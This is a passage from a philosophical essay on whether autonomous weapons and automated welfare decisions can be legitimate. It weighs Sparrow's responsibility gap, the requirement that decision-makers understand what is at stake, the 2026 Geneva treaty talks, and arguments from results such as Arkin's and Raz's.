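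So they have narrowed the gap without closing it. But the remaining gap is in blame, and on Bovens's definition someone can be accountable without being blameworthy. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. A company that sells it may owe those patients compensation even if selling it was right. A government could likewise have to explain why it allowed one civilian death in a hundred, take questions about it in parliament and pay the families.

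This satisfies only the institutional reading. The government can tell a widow why the army used a weapon that sometimes kills civilians, but not why the weapon killed her husband, and Sparrow thinks she has a right to the reasons for his death. The answer she gets is similar to what the family of someone who stepped on a mine could be told. But the widow of a man killed by a stray shell would not learn much more.

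### Accepting blame in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens concede more to Sparrow. They agree that somebody must be responsible for everything that happens in a war, that blaming the programmers would be unfair and that blaming a machine without feelings is pointless. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), they propose that before an army deploys the weapons, a president, general or other senior person should volunteer to publicly accept the blame for whatever the weapons do. The volunteer would also get any praise. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility and treat it as a burden that comes with a prestigious office. They compare the volunteer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what her officers do even when nobody can trace a causal link to her.

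The proposal gives the signatory a strong motive to find out whether the weapons are safe. If no suitably senior person will sign, the army should not use them. Champagne and Tonkens also think that it answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the officer accepts the blame beforehand, knowing that the weapons are unpredictable, whereas Sparrow imagines other people assigning it to her. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but say that her consent removes the arbitrariness.

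But consent may not be enough to make somebody guilty. If a mother offered to serve her son's prison sentence, a court would refuse, however freely she offered, because she did not commit the crime. Champagne and Tonkens themselves say that punishment should go only to people who deserve it. They could fairly reply that their signatory, unlike the mother, did something, because she approved a weapon that nobody could predict. But if approving the weapon makes her blameworthy, she would be just as blameworthy without signing anything.

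The signature could also help with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands in weapons programmes, because after a public commitment a court or parliament would at least know whom to question. The signatory could explain why she approved the weapon, though probably not why it bombed the column, so here too the proposal satisfies the institutional reading but not the strict one. To the objection that the army could simply replace a disgraced signatory, Champagne and Tonkens answer that people learn from disasters and fewer would sign after each one.

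Champagne and Tonkens also consider Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven's suggestion that engineers could reprogram a violent robot to keep it from repeating the offence. Masley says much the same about computers in general. Champagne and Tonkens agree that preventing another atrocity is very important, but reply that nobody would yet have answered for the first one.

### The commander's share and the soldier's

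Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, denies that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Sparrow fears that if a machine did the killing, nobody would bear the soldier's share of the responsibility, as distinct from the share of the generals and politicians who sent the soldier. Schieman replies that a weapon without moral understanding is a tool, however sophisticated, and that responsibility lies with the people who delegate a task to it and ought to know its limits. Schieman also objects that no soldier has ever been autonomous in Sparrow's sense, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and always share responsibility with the commanders who direct them.

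Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. During a mental health screening before the murders, Green had said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he had said something similar to his battalion commander. His superiors left him on duty with a gun. Green is clearly guilty, but Schieman holds that his superiors share the blame, though their failing was negligence. Schieman compares Green, who did not see the difference between combatants and civilians, to a capable weapon with no moral sense.

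The law partly supports holding commanders responsible. After the Second World War the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. The Yamashita standard, under which commanders answer for what they should have known, is named after his case. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, is more precise. It makes superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Prosecution has less legal support. American military law, for example, has no specific provision for charging commanders on this basis.

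Schieman's model for autonomous weapons is the Captor, an American naval mine that entered service in the late 1970s. It waited under water until its sensors picked up the sound of a Soviet submarine, then launched a torpedo. It could not detect whether there was a war on, so the officers who laid it had to decide where and when it was safe to use, and they were responsible for the risk to civilian ships. In general, the less a weapon can judge for itself, the more tightly commanders must restrict the times, places and targets for which they use it.

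This reply comes closest to satisfying the strict reading, because it treats the commander as the decider. That is convincing for the Captor, because the officers had in effect decided to sink any Soviet submarine that entered a certain stretch of sea. It is less convincing for the surrendering column, since no human decided to attack soldiers who had given up. A defender of the strict reading has to say whether the decision about a person is the decision to send the weapon or the selection of that person as a target. If it is the selection, Schieman's commander answers only for the earlier decision to send the weapon.

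There is also a legal difficulty, because the Protocol's rule concerns breaches by subordinates, and a tool is not a subordinate. A court could apply the rule to weapons by analogy, but Green's commanders were to blame in addition to Green, and in the case of the column there is no subordinate to blame.

Other critics attack Sparrow's assumption about control. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether autonomous weapons do harm. Lauwaert denies that responsibility requires control. In one of Lauwaert's examples, a fly gets into a scientist's eye, the scientist falls, and toxic substances escape and make many people ill. The scientist did not choose to fall but is still responsible, because keeping the windows closed was part of the job. The example suits commanders, whose job also includes taking precautions, but it does not quite show that control is unnecessary, since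 the scientist could have closed the windows. Lauwaert also rejects the premise that an act of war is permissible only if someone is responsible for it, partly because that premise conflicts with military theory and practice.

### Would it be unfair to blame the commander?

Whether a commander can answer for the death depends on what the commander knew and did. If tests had shown that the weapon could not recognise a surrender, and an officer sent it against troops who were likely to give up, prosecuting the officer would be fair. If the officer knew that it would occasionally hit the wrong people and judged the risk acceptable, the officer is responsible for taking that risk, as with artillery. Sparrow himself allows this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed building in a "responsibility advisor" that would tell commanders what responsibility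 they are taking on before they deploy a weapon, which would make it harder for them to plead ignorance.

The difficult case is a weapon that passed every reasonable test and that the officer used as the rules required, but then did something nobody had foreseen. Under the Protocol's rule, the officer would not be guilty, because they had no warning and took the feasible precautions. Schieman is less sympathetic, arguing that if holding commanders to a standard of competence is unfair, "so much the worse for fairness", because only commanders can make sure that soldiers and weapons kill within the rules. This argument might justify removing an officer from command after a disaster, but it hardly justifies imprisoning someone who was competent and unlucky.

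Sparrow's objection is about punishment, but the answerability condition does not always require punishment. An officer can be made to explain an attack to an inquiry, take hostile questions and risk losing a post without being treated as a war criminal. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, at least on the institutional reading. If a state licenses the weapons, names the people in charge and investigates the deaths, somebody can answer for those deaths without being treated unjustly.

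The replies to Sparrow make a weaker case about who hears the answer. The army that did the killing will usually run the inquiry, and an enemy soldier's mother cannot summon anyone to it. Most of the replies concentrate on finding a person to blame and say little about how she could demand an answer. She would have no more power to do so if a human pilot had bombed her son, so this is a reason to doubt that killing in war meets the answerability condition at all, rather than an objection to autonomous weapons in particular.

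### The treaty talks

Simpson and Müller report that variants of Sparrow's argument generally form the central moral case in the policy debate, and that Human Rights Watch credited it in a 2012 report against killer robots. According to the legal news service Jurist, the organisation has since warned of accountability gaps again. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, published a few days before governments met in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch argued that failure to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

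The meeting was the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its members act by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal. Jurist reports that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and the conference ended on 21 November without that mandate. The members agreed that a group of government experts would draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is done.

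The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. It pointed to an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Russia's legal position resembles Schieman's, though someone could agree with Schieman about commanders and still want a treaty to spell out what they must do.

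Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist more cautiously describes them as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots was disappointed, and campaigners saw the compromise as the lowest common denominator, according to a press report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

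The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants those rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026, *ICRC president*), told the UN Security Council that people must keep control of how wars are fought, whatever weapons or methods they use.

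Human control would deal with Sparrow's problem, since a person who really controlled the attack could fairly be blamed for it. But a treaty could require an officer to approve every strike without requiring anyone to explain the strikes to the families of the people they killed. If the experts also want to meet the answerability condition, they will have to write rules for investigating deaths and reporting the results. Until they finish, a prosecutor with a case like the surrendering column would have to rely on existing law, including the Protocol's rule that a commander who had no warning and took every feasible precaution is not responsible.

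## Must the decision-maker understand what is at stake?

Suppose the experts drafting the treaty succeed, so that a named officer answers for every autonomous weapon, investigators look into every death, and a dead soldier's mother can question someone who has to reply. Many opponents of these weapons would still object that when the weapon selected her son, it did not understand that it was about to end a man's life, and no human was there to understand it either. This objection rests on the understanding condition, and it would stand even if there were no responsibility gap.

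Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early case that a decision-maker must understand what is at stake. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that there are things computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. He allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions as a judge or a psychiatrist, but he thought nobody should accept the basis for those decisions, because the computer had never faced human problems as a human being does.

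Weizenbaum wrote that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", which leaves open what to do if somebody finds out how. He also held that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, which would be a reason never to give computers such tasks. Most philosophers who argue about autonomous weapons assume that the machine understands nothing, and disagree about why this should matter if it makes the right choices.

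### More than knowing the facts

The condition is easy to defend if a lack of understanding leads to mistakes. But anyone who defends it that way must give it up if machines turn out to make fewer mistakes than people. The stronger claim is that something would be wrong even if the weapon attacked only people the law allowed it to attack.

On this claim, understanding has to mean more than knowing what will happen. A vengeful soldier may know well what a death will mean to the victim's family, and kill for that reason. So in its strongest form, the condition requires a decision-maker who knows what the decision will do to the person, counts that effect as a reason against the decision, and could hold back because of it.

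Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defend something close to this requirement in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules cannot reproduce it. They also argue that even if a machine's decisions matched the best human ones, it could not make them for the right reasons. They compare the machine to a soldier who kills only lawful targets but who enlisted because he hated the enemy's race. Most people would rather not send that soldier to war.

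They conclude only that a machine's decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect, which is compatible with those decisions being better overall. Defenders of the understanding condition go further and claim that the decisions are illegitimate. To establish this, they have to show that the person affected is entitled to a decision-maker who understands what is at stake, not just that we would prefer one.

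### Treating an enemy as a person

Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre*, published in 1972 during the Vietnam War, is the usual source for such an entitlement. Nagel thought there were things an army may not do, whatever it stands to gain, and he looked for a principle that would forbid massacres without forbidding war. He proposed that whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject". The victim should be able to recognise the act as a response to him, not just to a situation he happens to be part of.

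Nagel tests this by asking what an attacker could say to the victim. A rescuer who can't save everybody from a sinking ship can tell a drowning man that she has to leave him to save the others. Nobody could have justified the bombing of Hiroshima to its people by saying that the Americans had to burn them to give Japan's government a reason to surrender. A soldier who fires at someone who is firing at him passes the test, because he is responding to what that person is doing. So the principle allows killing in war but rules out attacks on civilians.

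Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, applies Nagel's principle to autonomous weapons. He accepts that such weapons might tell targets apart more reliably than people can where there are few civilians, as in submarine warfare, air combat or attacks on tanks. But he objects that a soldier who asks whether someone is a civilian is also acknowledging that this person may have a right not to be attacked, and that this acknowledgement is a relationship between two people. When a weapon does the sorting, Sparrow says, that relationship is missing, and in a fundamental sense "there is no one who decides".

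The same thought applies to Denise, though nobody is trying to harm her. An official could tell her that he has to stop the payment because she no longer qualifies. A program can print the same sentence, so any difference between the official and the program must come from something other than the words, and on Nagel's view it comes from whether anybody means them.

### A human judgement in every case

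Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks the law already requires a decision-maker to understand what is at stake. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that nobody may delegate to a machine the authority to start using lethal force, and that a human must make an informed, considered decision about the lives at stake each time.

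Asaro's best evidence is the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders have no table of values for this comparison. Asaro suggests that, to some extent, people settle what a life or an objective is worth in the course of weighing them. If so, there is no correct answer for a machine to calculate, however good its sensors are. The rule that civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting is nearly as hard to apply. It requires judging whether a person's act is likely to cause enough harm, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether the person is acting to help one side or, say, in self-defense.

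Asaro thinks putting a person in front of a screen is not enough unless that person has time to deliberate, proper training, relevant information, and accountability for the result. He says that someone who has to approve a stream of targets by pressing a button may be no better than an automaton, and that it is irresponsible to design a system that puts people in that position. If a machine could distinguish civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would have it advise the soldiers.

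He applies the same reasoning to courts. He describes due process as the right to question the rules, and whether they fit the case, by appealing to human understanding. He argues that human judgement is "constitutive of the system of justice". On this view, a computer's verdict would not be a verdict at all, however well the computer performed. He thinks one could argue similarly about deportation, eviction and the denial of healthcare, and the argument could then extend to Denise's benefit.

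A critic can fairly reply that this settles the question by definition. Asaro gives his claim some independent support by saying that no known computer system can draw insight from contradictory points of view, as a judge must. That was reasonable in 2012, but language models now set out rival readings of a statute on request. Without that support, his claim only requires the officials to be human. That differs from requiring them to understand what is at stake, because it would exclude even a machine that understood Denise perfectly.

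In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2017) draws the opposite conclusion from much the same material. He argues that law and morality resemble automata in their structure and that people can design automata without human biases, so anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to formulate, administer and enforce it. His case is strongest where officials bend clear rules for people they like, while Asaro's is strongest where something happens that the rule-writers never foresaw. Both happen in any large system, so neither argument settles the matter for every kind of decision.

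### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons in 2013, while he was the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates whether machines can choose targets properly from whether they should. He expects machines to get steadily better at choosing targets, but argues that "death by algorithm" would violate the rights to life and dignity even of soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill.

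The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, and Heyns argues that killing is arbitrary if no human being has deliberated about it. He compares such killing to the mandatory death penalty. Many human rights lawyers think that even if executions are sometimes permissible, a legislature may not make them mandatory for everyone who meets certain criteria, because a judge must consider whether the particular defendant has to die. Someone who programs an autonomous weapon likewise decides in advance that whoever fits a description will be killed, while those people are still hypothetical.

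Heyns partly acknowledges an obvious difficulty with the comparison to sentencing. The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because of their status, regardless of what each has done, so an enemy soldier has no right to the individual consideration that a defendant gets. But the comparison still holds in one respect, because the law permits soldiers to kill the enemy without usually requiring it. An attack must therefore be lawful, and a human being must also think it warranted. Heyns objects that autonomous weapons remove this second requirement, much as a mandatory sentence removes the judge's power to be merciful.

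Heyns's example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have been lawful and would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. He escorted it to safety instead. Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity, but he thinks it matters that the chance is not zero. If machines could lawfully kill people, nobody could even hope for mercy from them.

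Engineers could build in restraint, though. Heyns himself points out that a robot has no life to protect and could hold its fire until somebody shot at it. Such a weapon might spare far more people than merciful soldiers do. He replies that manufacturers may well set their machines to use all the force the law allows, because buyers will want that. This is a guess about customers, and a treaty could prohibit such settings. A stronger reply is that a cautious setting is not mercy, because it involves no pity. That seems true, but it might not matter to the people the weapon spared.

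Heyns also cites the German Constitutional Court, which in 2006 struck down a law allowing the defence minister to order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, partly because this would violate the passengers' dignity. He thinks part of the problem was that parliament had decided in advance about a hypothetical case. But the law still required a minister to decide in the real emergency, knowing who was on board. The case supports the idea that dignity can outweigh the number of lives saved, but it does little to show that dignity requires human deliberation, because the minister's decision would have involved some deliberation.

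Heyns's condition is less demanding than Asaro's. He wants deliberation somewhere in the chain of decisions leading to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot. For instance, a commander might send an autonomous weapon into a building to find and kill one identified enemy leader soon after its release, sparing the civilians a bomb would have killed. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control, since somebody would have considered whether that man should die, even though a machine fired the shot.

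### Judges who could stand in the dock

The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect machines to outperform human experts, so they too look for a defence of human judgement that does not depend on results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy, decision-makers should be subject to the same kind of decisions they make. Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors who convict a neighbour know that they could one day be on trial before other neighbours. No one can imprison a computer, so it has no reason to imagine itself in the defendant's place.

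This helps explain what Weizenbaum meant when he said that a computer does not face human problems. The official who stops Denise's payment could develop multiple sclerosis and have to fill in the same form. The argument also gives Denise a complaint about equality, because a program has a kind of power over her that nobody could have over it.

But many human decision-makers are not exposed in this way. Judges who are citizens cannot be deported from their own country, yet they order deportations every day. A rich judge is unlikely ever to face eviction. If these judges pass the test because we can imagine their positions reversed, the test is very weak. If they fail, it rules out much of ordinary justice. Being vulnerable also doesn't guarantee understanding, since an official who might fall ill may never think about it.

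In war, the idea would be that people may kill only while they risk being killed, a view Heyns mentions with some sympathy. Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, also argues for a categorical ban, based on the relationship between people and machines. But few opponents of autonomous weapons would insist on equal risk, because that would also rule out drone pilots and much artillery.

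### Missiles, mines and tools

Sparrow himself raises the most damaging objection to the argument from Nagel. The argument assumes that the weapon does the killing. If the weapon is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills, and the officer is a human being who understands what death is. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, takes this view and says that such weapons cannot commit war crimes and can only malfunction or make mistakes.

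An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon without knowing who will die is in the same position as officers who use some older weapons. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away almost certainly doesn't know who is there. Landmines are a more extreme case, since they kill whoever steps on them. If these weapons allow a relationship of respect, Sparrow can't see why an autonomous weapon should not. He adds that people are uneasy about long-range killing, and especially about mines, so the comparison might make them think worse of the older weapons and no better of the new ones.

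He also notices that the more defenders of autonomous weapons praise a machine for making complex decisions without an operator, the harder it is to believe their claim that it merely carries out the operator's intention. The same difficulty led him to say in 2007 that nobody could fairly answer for the deaths these weapons cause. But by 2016 he had come to suspect that the problem arises only for machines with some real agency of their own. He concedes that at least some of the weapons military laboratories were designing would probably have none.

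So Sparrow falls back on an argument about what people take the use of such a weapon to mean. Armies may not mutilate the bodies of enemy soldiers. The dead don't suffer from it, and customs differ on what counts as mutilation, but it is still a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He takes this to reflect a widely shared belief that sending a robot to kill someone shows profound disrespect for the value of that person's life. If that is what the act means in our society, then the officer who launches the weapon does have a relationship with the people it kills, but a disrespectful one. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a treaty that treats autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, although he admits that it is a much weaker case than critics of the weapons would like.

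This objection has two weaknesses. Conventions change, and the objection would no longer apply if people got used to these weapons. People may also be hostile to them because they imagine that the machine itself decides who dies. Sparrow allows that this may be a mistake, and if it is, it is a poor basis for a law. He could answer that an act can be insulting even if people are offended for mistaken reasons. An officer who knows that the families of the dead will regard a killing by robot as contemptuous, and uses robots anyway when other weapons would do, shows some contempt for them whatever the reason for their feelings.

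Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, call the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. They also argue, against Sparrow, that if it would be permissible to send ordinary soldiers, and autonomous weapons would probably kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it. This doesn't contradict the paper on right reasons they wrote with Strawser a year earlier, because a decision can be deficient in one way and still be the right one to make.

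Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later suggested another explanation in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that soldiers on both sides are party to a kind of contract. By joining the fight, each soldier gives up only the right not to be attacked by other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they are taking. A commander can't transfer this permission to attack to a machine. Unlike Sparrow's fallback, this account doesn't depend on public opinion, but it does depend on the terms of an unwritten contract and on the machine being more than a tool. If the machine is only a tool, the commander is using the permission without transferring it.

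### Soldiers as they are

Many human soldiers would fail the condition too. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defends autonomous weapons, relies on a survey of US troops in Iraq that the Army's Surgeon General published in 2006. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls the numbers of war crimes that soldiers admitted to, or had seen and not reported, staggering. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law, centres his critique on this point, arguing that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is never overcome by fear or rage, and that no such soldier exists.

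A defender of the condition can accept that soldiers who kill out of hatred or boredom may fail it. Their decisions would then be wrong too, and armies should train and supervise them better. Heyns replies that some people don't understand what it means to take a life, but machines by their nature never can. That is a reason to prefer people as a class, but it helps less when choosing between a particular machine and a particular platoon.

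In a symposium on Heller's article that concluded in 2025, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic answer that machines cannot understand human situations or the horror of a violent death, and that killing has moral meaning only for those who can. They say this matters even though they do not think human soldiers are good. Heller had pointed to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at an area without knowing who is in it. Schwarz and Renic reply that knowing a target's characteristics is different from understanding what it is to kill someone. A soldier who fires into a wood doesn't know whom he may hit, but he knows he may be killing a person.

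This answers the missile and mine cases well, because it shows that someone can understand an act without knowing the victim. But an officer who launches an autonomous weapon also knows that it may kill people, so Schwarz and Renic need to say that the officer's understanding comes too early and is too general, since nobody can foresee exactly what the weapon will do. That makes the difference one of degree. An officer who sends the weapon into one building for ten minutes understands nearly as much as one who fires a missile at it, while an officer who lets it roam a province for a month understands much less.

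They also describe how armies already use AI to find targets. Project Maven, an American system, searches large amounts of data and suggests targets. People still approve each one, but an operator may approve as many as 80 in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Asaro's automaton is no longer hypothetical, and these operators don't meet the condition of understanding what is at stake, even though they are human. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026) similarly suggests that commanders should not think of systems that advise them as passive tools.

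In his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) restates his position that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon would obey the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks that could happen soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in crowded cities. He adds that much of the law deliberately depends on things that people can see. Soldiers in uniform are targets even if they do not intend to fight, and those who want to surrender have not done so until they put up their hands or wave a white flag. Heller grants that some cases do need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

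He is also sceptical about mercy. He argues that sparing people whom the law allows soldiers to kill is more likely to make war crueller than more humane, especially since soldiers who feel compassion also feel fear and hatred. For example, a bomber that is allowed to get home can fly again. He also complains that his critics never explain why a weapon that doesn't understand the value of life would cause more violence.

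Schwarz and Renic predict that autonomous weapons will make war worse, so they owe Heller an explanation. But someone could hold the understanding condition without making that prediction, and say that the killings would wrong the people killed even if these wars were less violent. Heller answers that rejecting a weapon that would reduce civilian deaths is ethically problematic. This is the hardest objection to meet, because the respect is owed to a soldier whom the army may kill anyway, while civilians who could have lived would die because the weapon was rejected.

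Heyns accepts that his view could lead to more deaths. He points out that human rights lawyers also reject torture and mass surveillance in cases where these would save people, because the life worth protecting is a *dignified* life, not mere biological survival. The comparison with torture works only if being killed by a machine is a serious wrong on top of being killed. That extra wrong is much harder to describe than the wrong of torture, because the soldier in this case dies either way, perhaps from the same type of missile. It could plausibly decide the matter when a machine and a human soldier would do about equally well, but it is hard to believe that it outweighs hundreds of civilian lives. The modest conclusion of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would give it roughly this limited weight.

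### What understanding adds to answerability

Requiring the decision-maker to understand what is at stake protects people even when nobody will ask questions on their behalf, as with a soldier who has no relatives or a claimant too ill to appeal.

Its most distinctive contribution concerns harm that the rules allow. If Stigler had shot down the bomber, he would have done nothing wrong by any standard an inquiry could apply. Only someone who understood what the crew stood to lose, and let that influence the decision, could have spared them. When the law allows leniency, a decision-maker who doesn't understand what is at stake removes a protection that no later hearing can restore. Australia's automatic welfare cancellations removed this kind of protection.

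Understanding matters less where the rules leave no such freedom. Officials award Personal Independence Payment on a points scale, and an official who sympathises with Denise can't give her points she doesn't qualify for. An official who understands her illness might still doubt a report written on one of her good days.

The condition is also much harder to enforce, as the *Morgan* cases showed, because a court can't see what an official was thinking. In practice the law could only require the things that make understanding possible, such as time, information and the authority to say no. An official could have all of these and still stop the payment without thinking about her at all.

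## Can a decision be legitimate when nobody answers for it?

An official can meet both conditions and still get Denise's case wrong. If a program would decide cases like hers correctly more often, she could fairly ask why she should care whether anybody answers for it or grasps what the money means to her. Some critics of the answerability condition argue in this way that good decisions are enough. Others point out that people already let juries, judges, voters and lotteries settle very serious matters, and that nobody can make them explain the result.

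### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known theory on which making good decisions comes close to being enough for legitimacy. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", and his general answer is that authorities exist to serve the people under them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's two main conditions for legitimacy. Under the normal justification thesis, people must be able to act better on reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Under the independence condition, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than women choose for themselves, but she would still have no authority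 over whom they marry.

Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The members want the marina to run well, the board knows more about running it than any one of them, and hardly anyone thinks it important to make up her own mind about inflatable slides. So the members should obey the ban and not reopen the question whenever they want to use a slide. Raz compares this to a judge's ruling, which replaces the arguments the two sides made.

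Neither condition requires the board to answer to anyone. Denise is in a similar position to the members. She has her own reasons to take no more than the benefit rules allow, since other people pay for the scheme and other claimants depend on it. Like most people, she is also a poor judge of her own claim. If the program applies the rules better than she or any official could, she seems to have the same reason to accept its result as the members have to obey the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of theory instrumentalist. It lists rival theories that base authority on consent, on principles the subjects agree to, on ties like those of friendship and family, or on democracy.

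However, Raz's theory helps the critic less than it first appears to. Raz says that meeting the two conditions is not always enough, because other moral considerations may also count. He also requires that subjects be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. Denise could not tell from an unexplained letter whether the program is any good. But the department could deal with this by publishing independent tests of the program, without having to discuss her case with her.

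Darwall also objects to Raz, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), that results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose Denise would fill in her tax return much better by doing whatever her sister, an accountant, told her. She would be sensible to listen, but her sister would not acquire a right to be obeyed, and could not complain of being wronged if Denise ignored her. Raz's independence condition doesn't obviously help here, since few people care about making their own decisions on a tax return. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities in particular. A junta that ran the benefits system better than an elected government would seem to pass it.

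The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that those with power must use it for the right ends and in the right way, and must also be the right people to have it. A good record is not enough to show that all three conditions are met. Suppose a hacker breaks into the department's computers and decides a thousand claims, and an audit later finds every decision correct. Most people would think that the department still had to decide the claims itself. A follower of Raz could explain this by saying that the benefits system would collapse if anyone could do what the hacker did. That is true, but the hacker's victims seem to have a complaint beyond the risk that others might copy him less skilfully.

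### Arkin's case for the robots

Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the "responsibility advisor", applies the argument from results to war in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He does not expect any machine to behave perfectly in battle, but he is convinced that machines could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. A robot can hold its fire, as Heyns accepts. It can also have better sensors than a human, combine information faster, and act without fear or anger. And it can avoid scenario fulfilment, where people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

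Much of his argument concerns how soldiers behave. In the Surgeon General's survey of American troops in Iraq, about one in ten reported mistreating civilians, by hitting them or destroying property for no good reason. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Fifty-five per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines agreed they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

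That last figure matters for answerability because if soldiers keep quiet, nobody can hold the killers to account. Arkin suggests that robots serving alongside soldiers could record what everybody does and report violations. He does not reject the answerability condition outright. His *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) says that a human must always bear responsibility for using such weapons, and supports a moratorium until they meet international standards. But he adds that if robots would spare more civilians than soldiers do, armies may have a moral duty to use them. Someone who accepts this duty even where no one could properly answer for what the robots did would have to reject the condition altogether.

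### Counting the errors

Arkin was making a prediction, but in some fields people can now measure whether machines judge better. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a study of MAI-DxO, a tool in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, argue about them and choose tests step by step. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the tool was right 83 per cent of the time. Physicians were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22 per cent without. On emergency cases the tool scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47. Park Jung-min (2026), of the South Korean news site iNews24, reports the objection that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. Even so, the gap is large enough to make the critic's premise about accuracy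 easy to believe.

In a 2020 lecture, *Assessing the Intersection Between Technology and Human Rights*, Heyns supposed that people make mistakes perhaps 40 per cent of the time and that computers make mistakes in targeting 10 per cent of the time. He said he did not know the real figures, but these serve as an example. At those rates, people would get 400 of 1,000 decisions wrong and machines 100. How much would appeals have to achieve to make up for this gap?

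Suppose that people can appeal against the human decisions, and that appeals correct a share *r* of the errors, while nobody can appeal against the machine. The human system then leaves 400 × (1 − *r*) errors uncorrected. This equals the machine's 100 when *r* is 75 per cent. In general, if *h* is the human error rate and *m* the machine's, the two systems leave the same number of errors when

*r* = 1 − *m*/*h*

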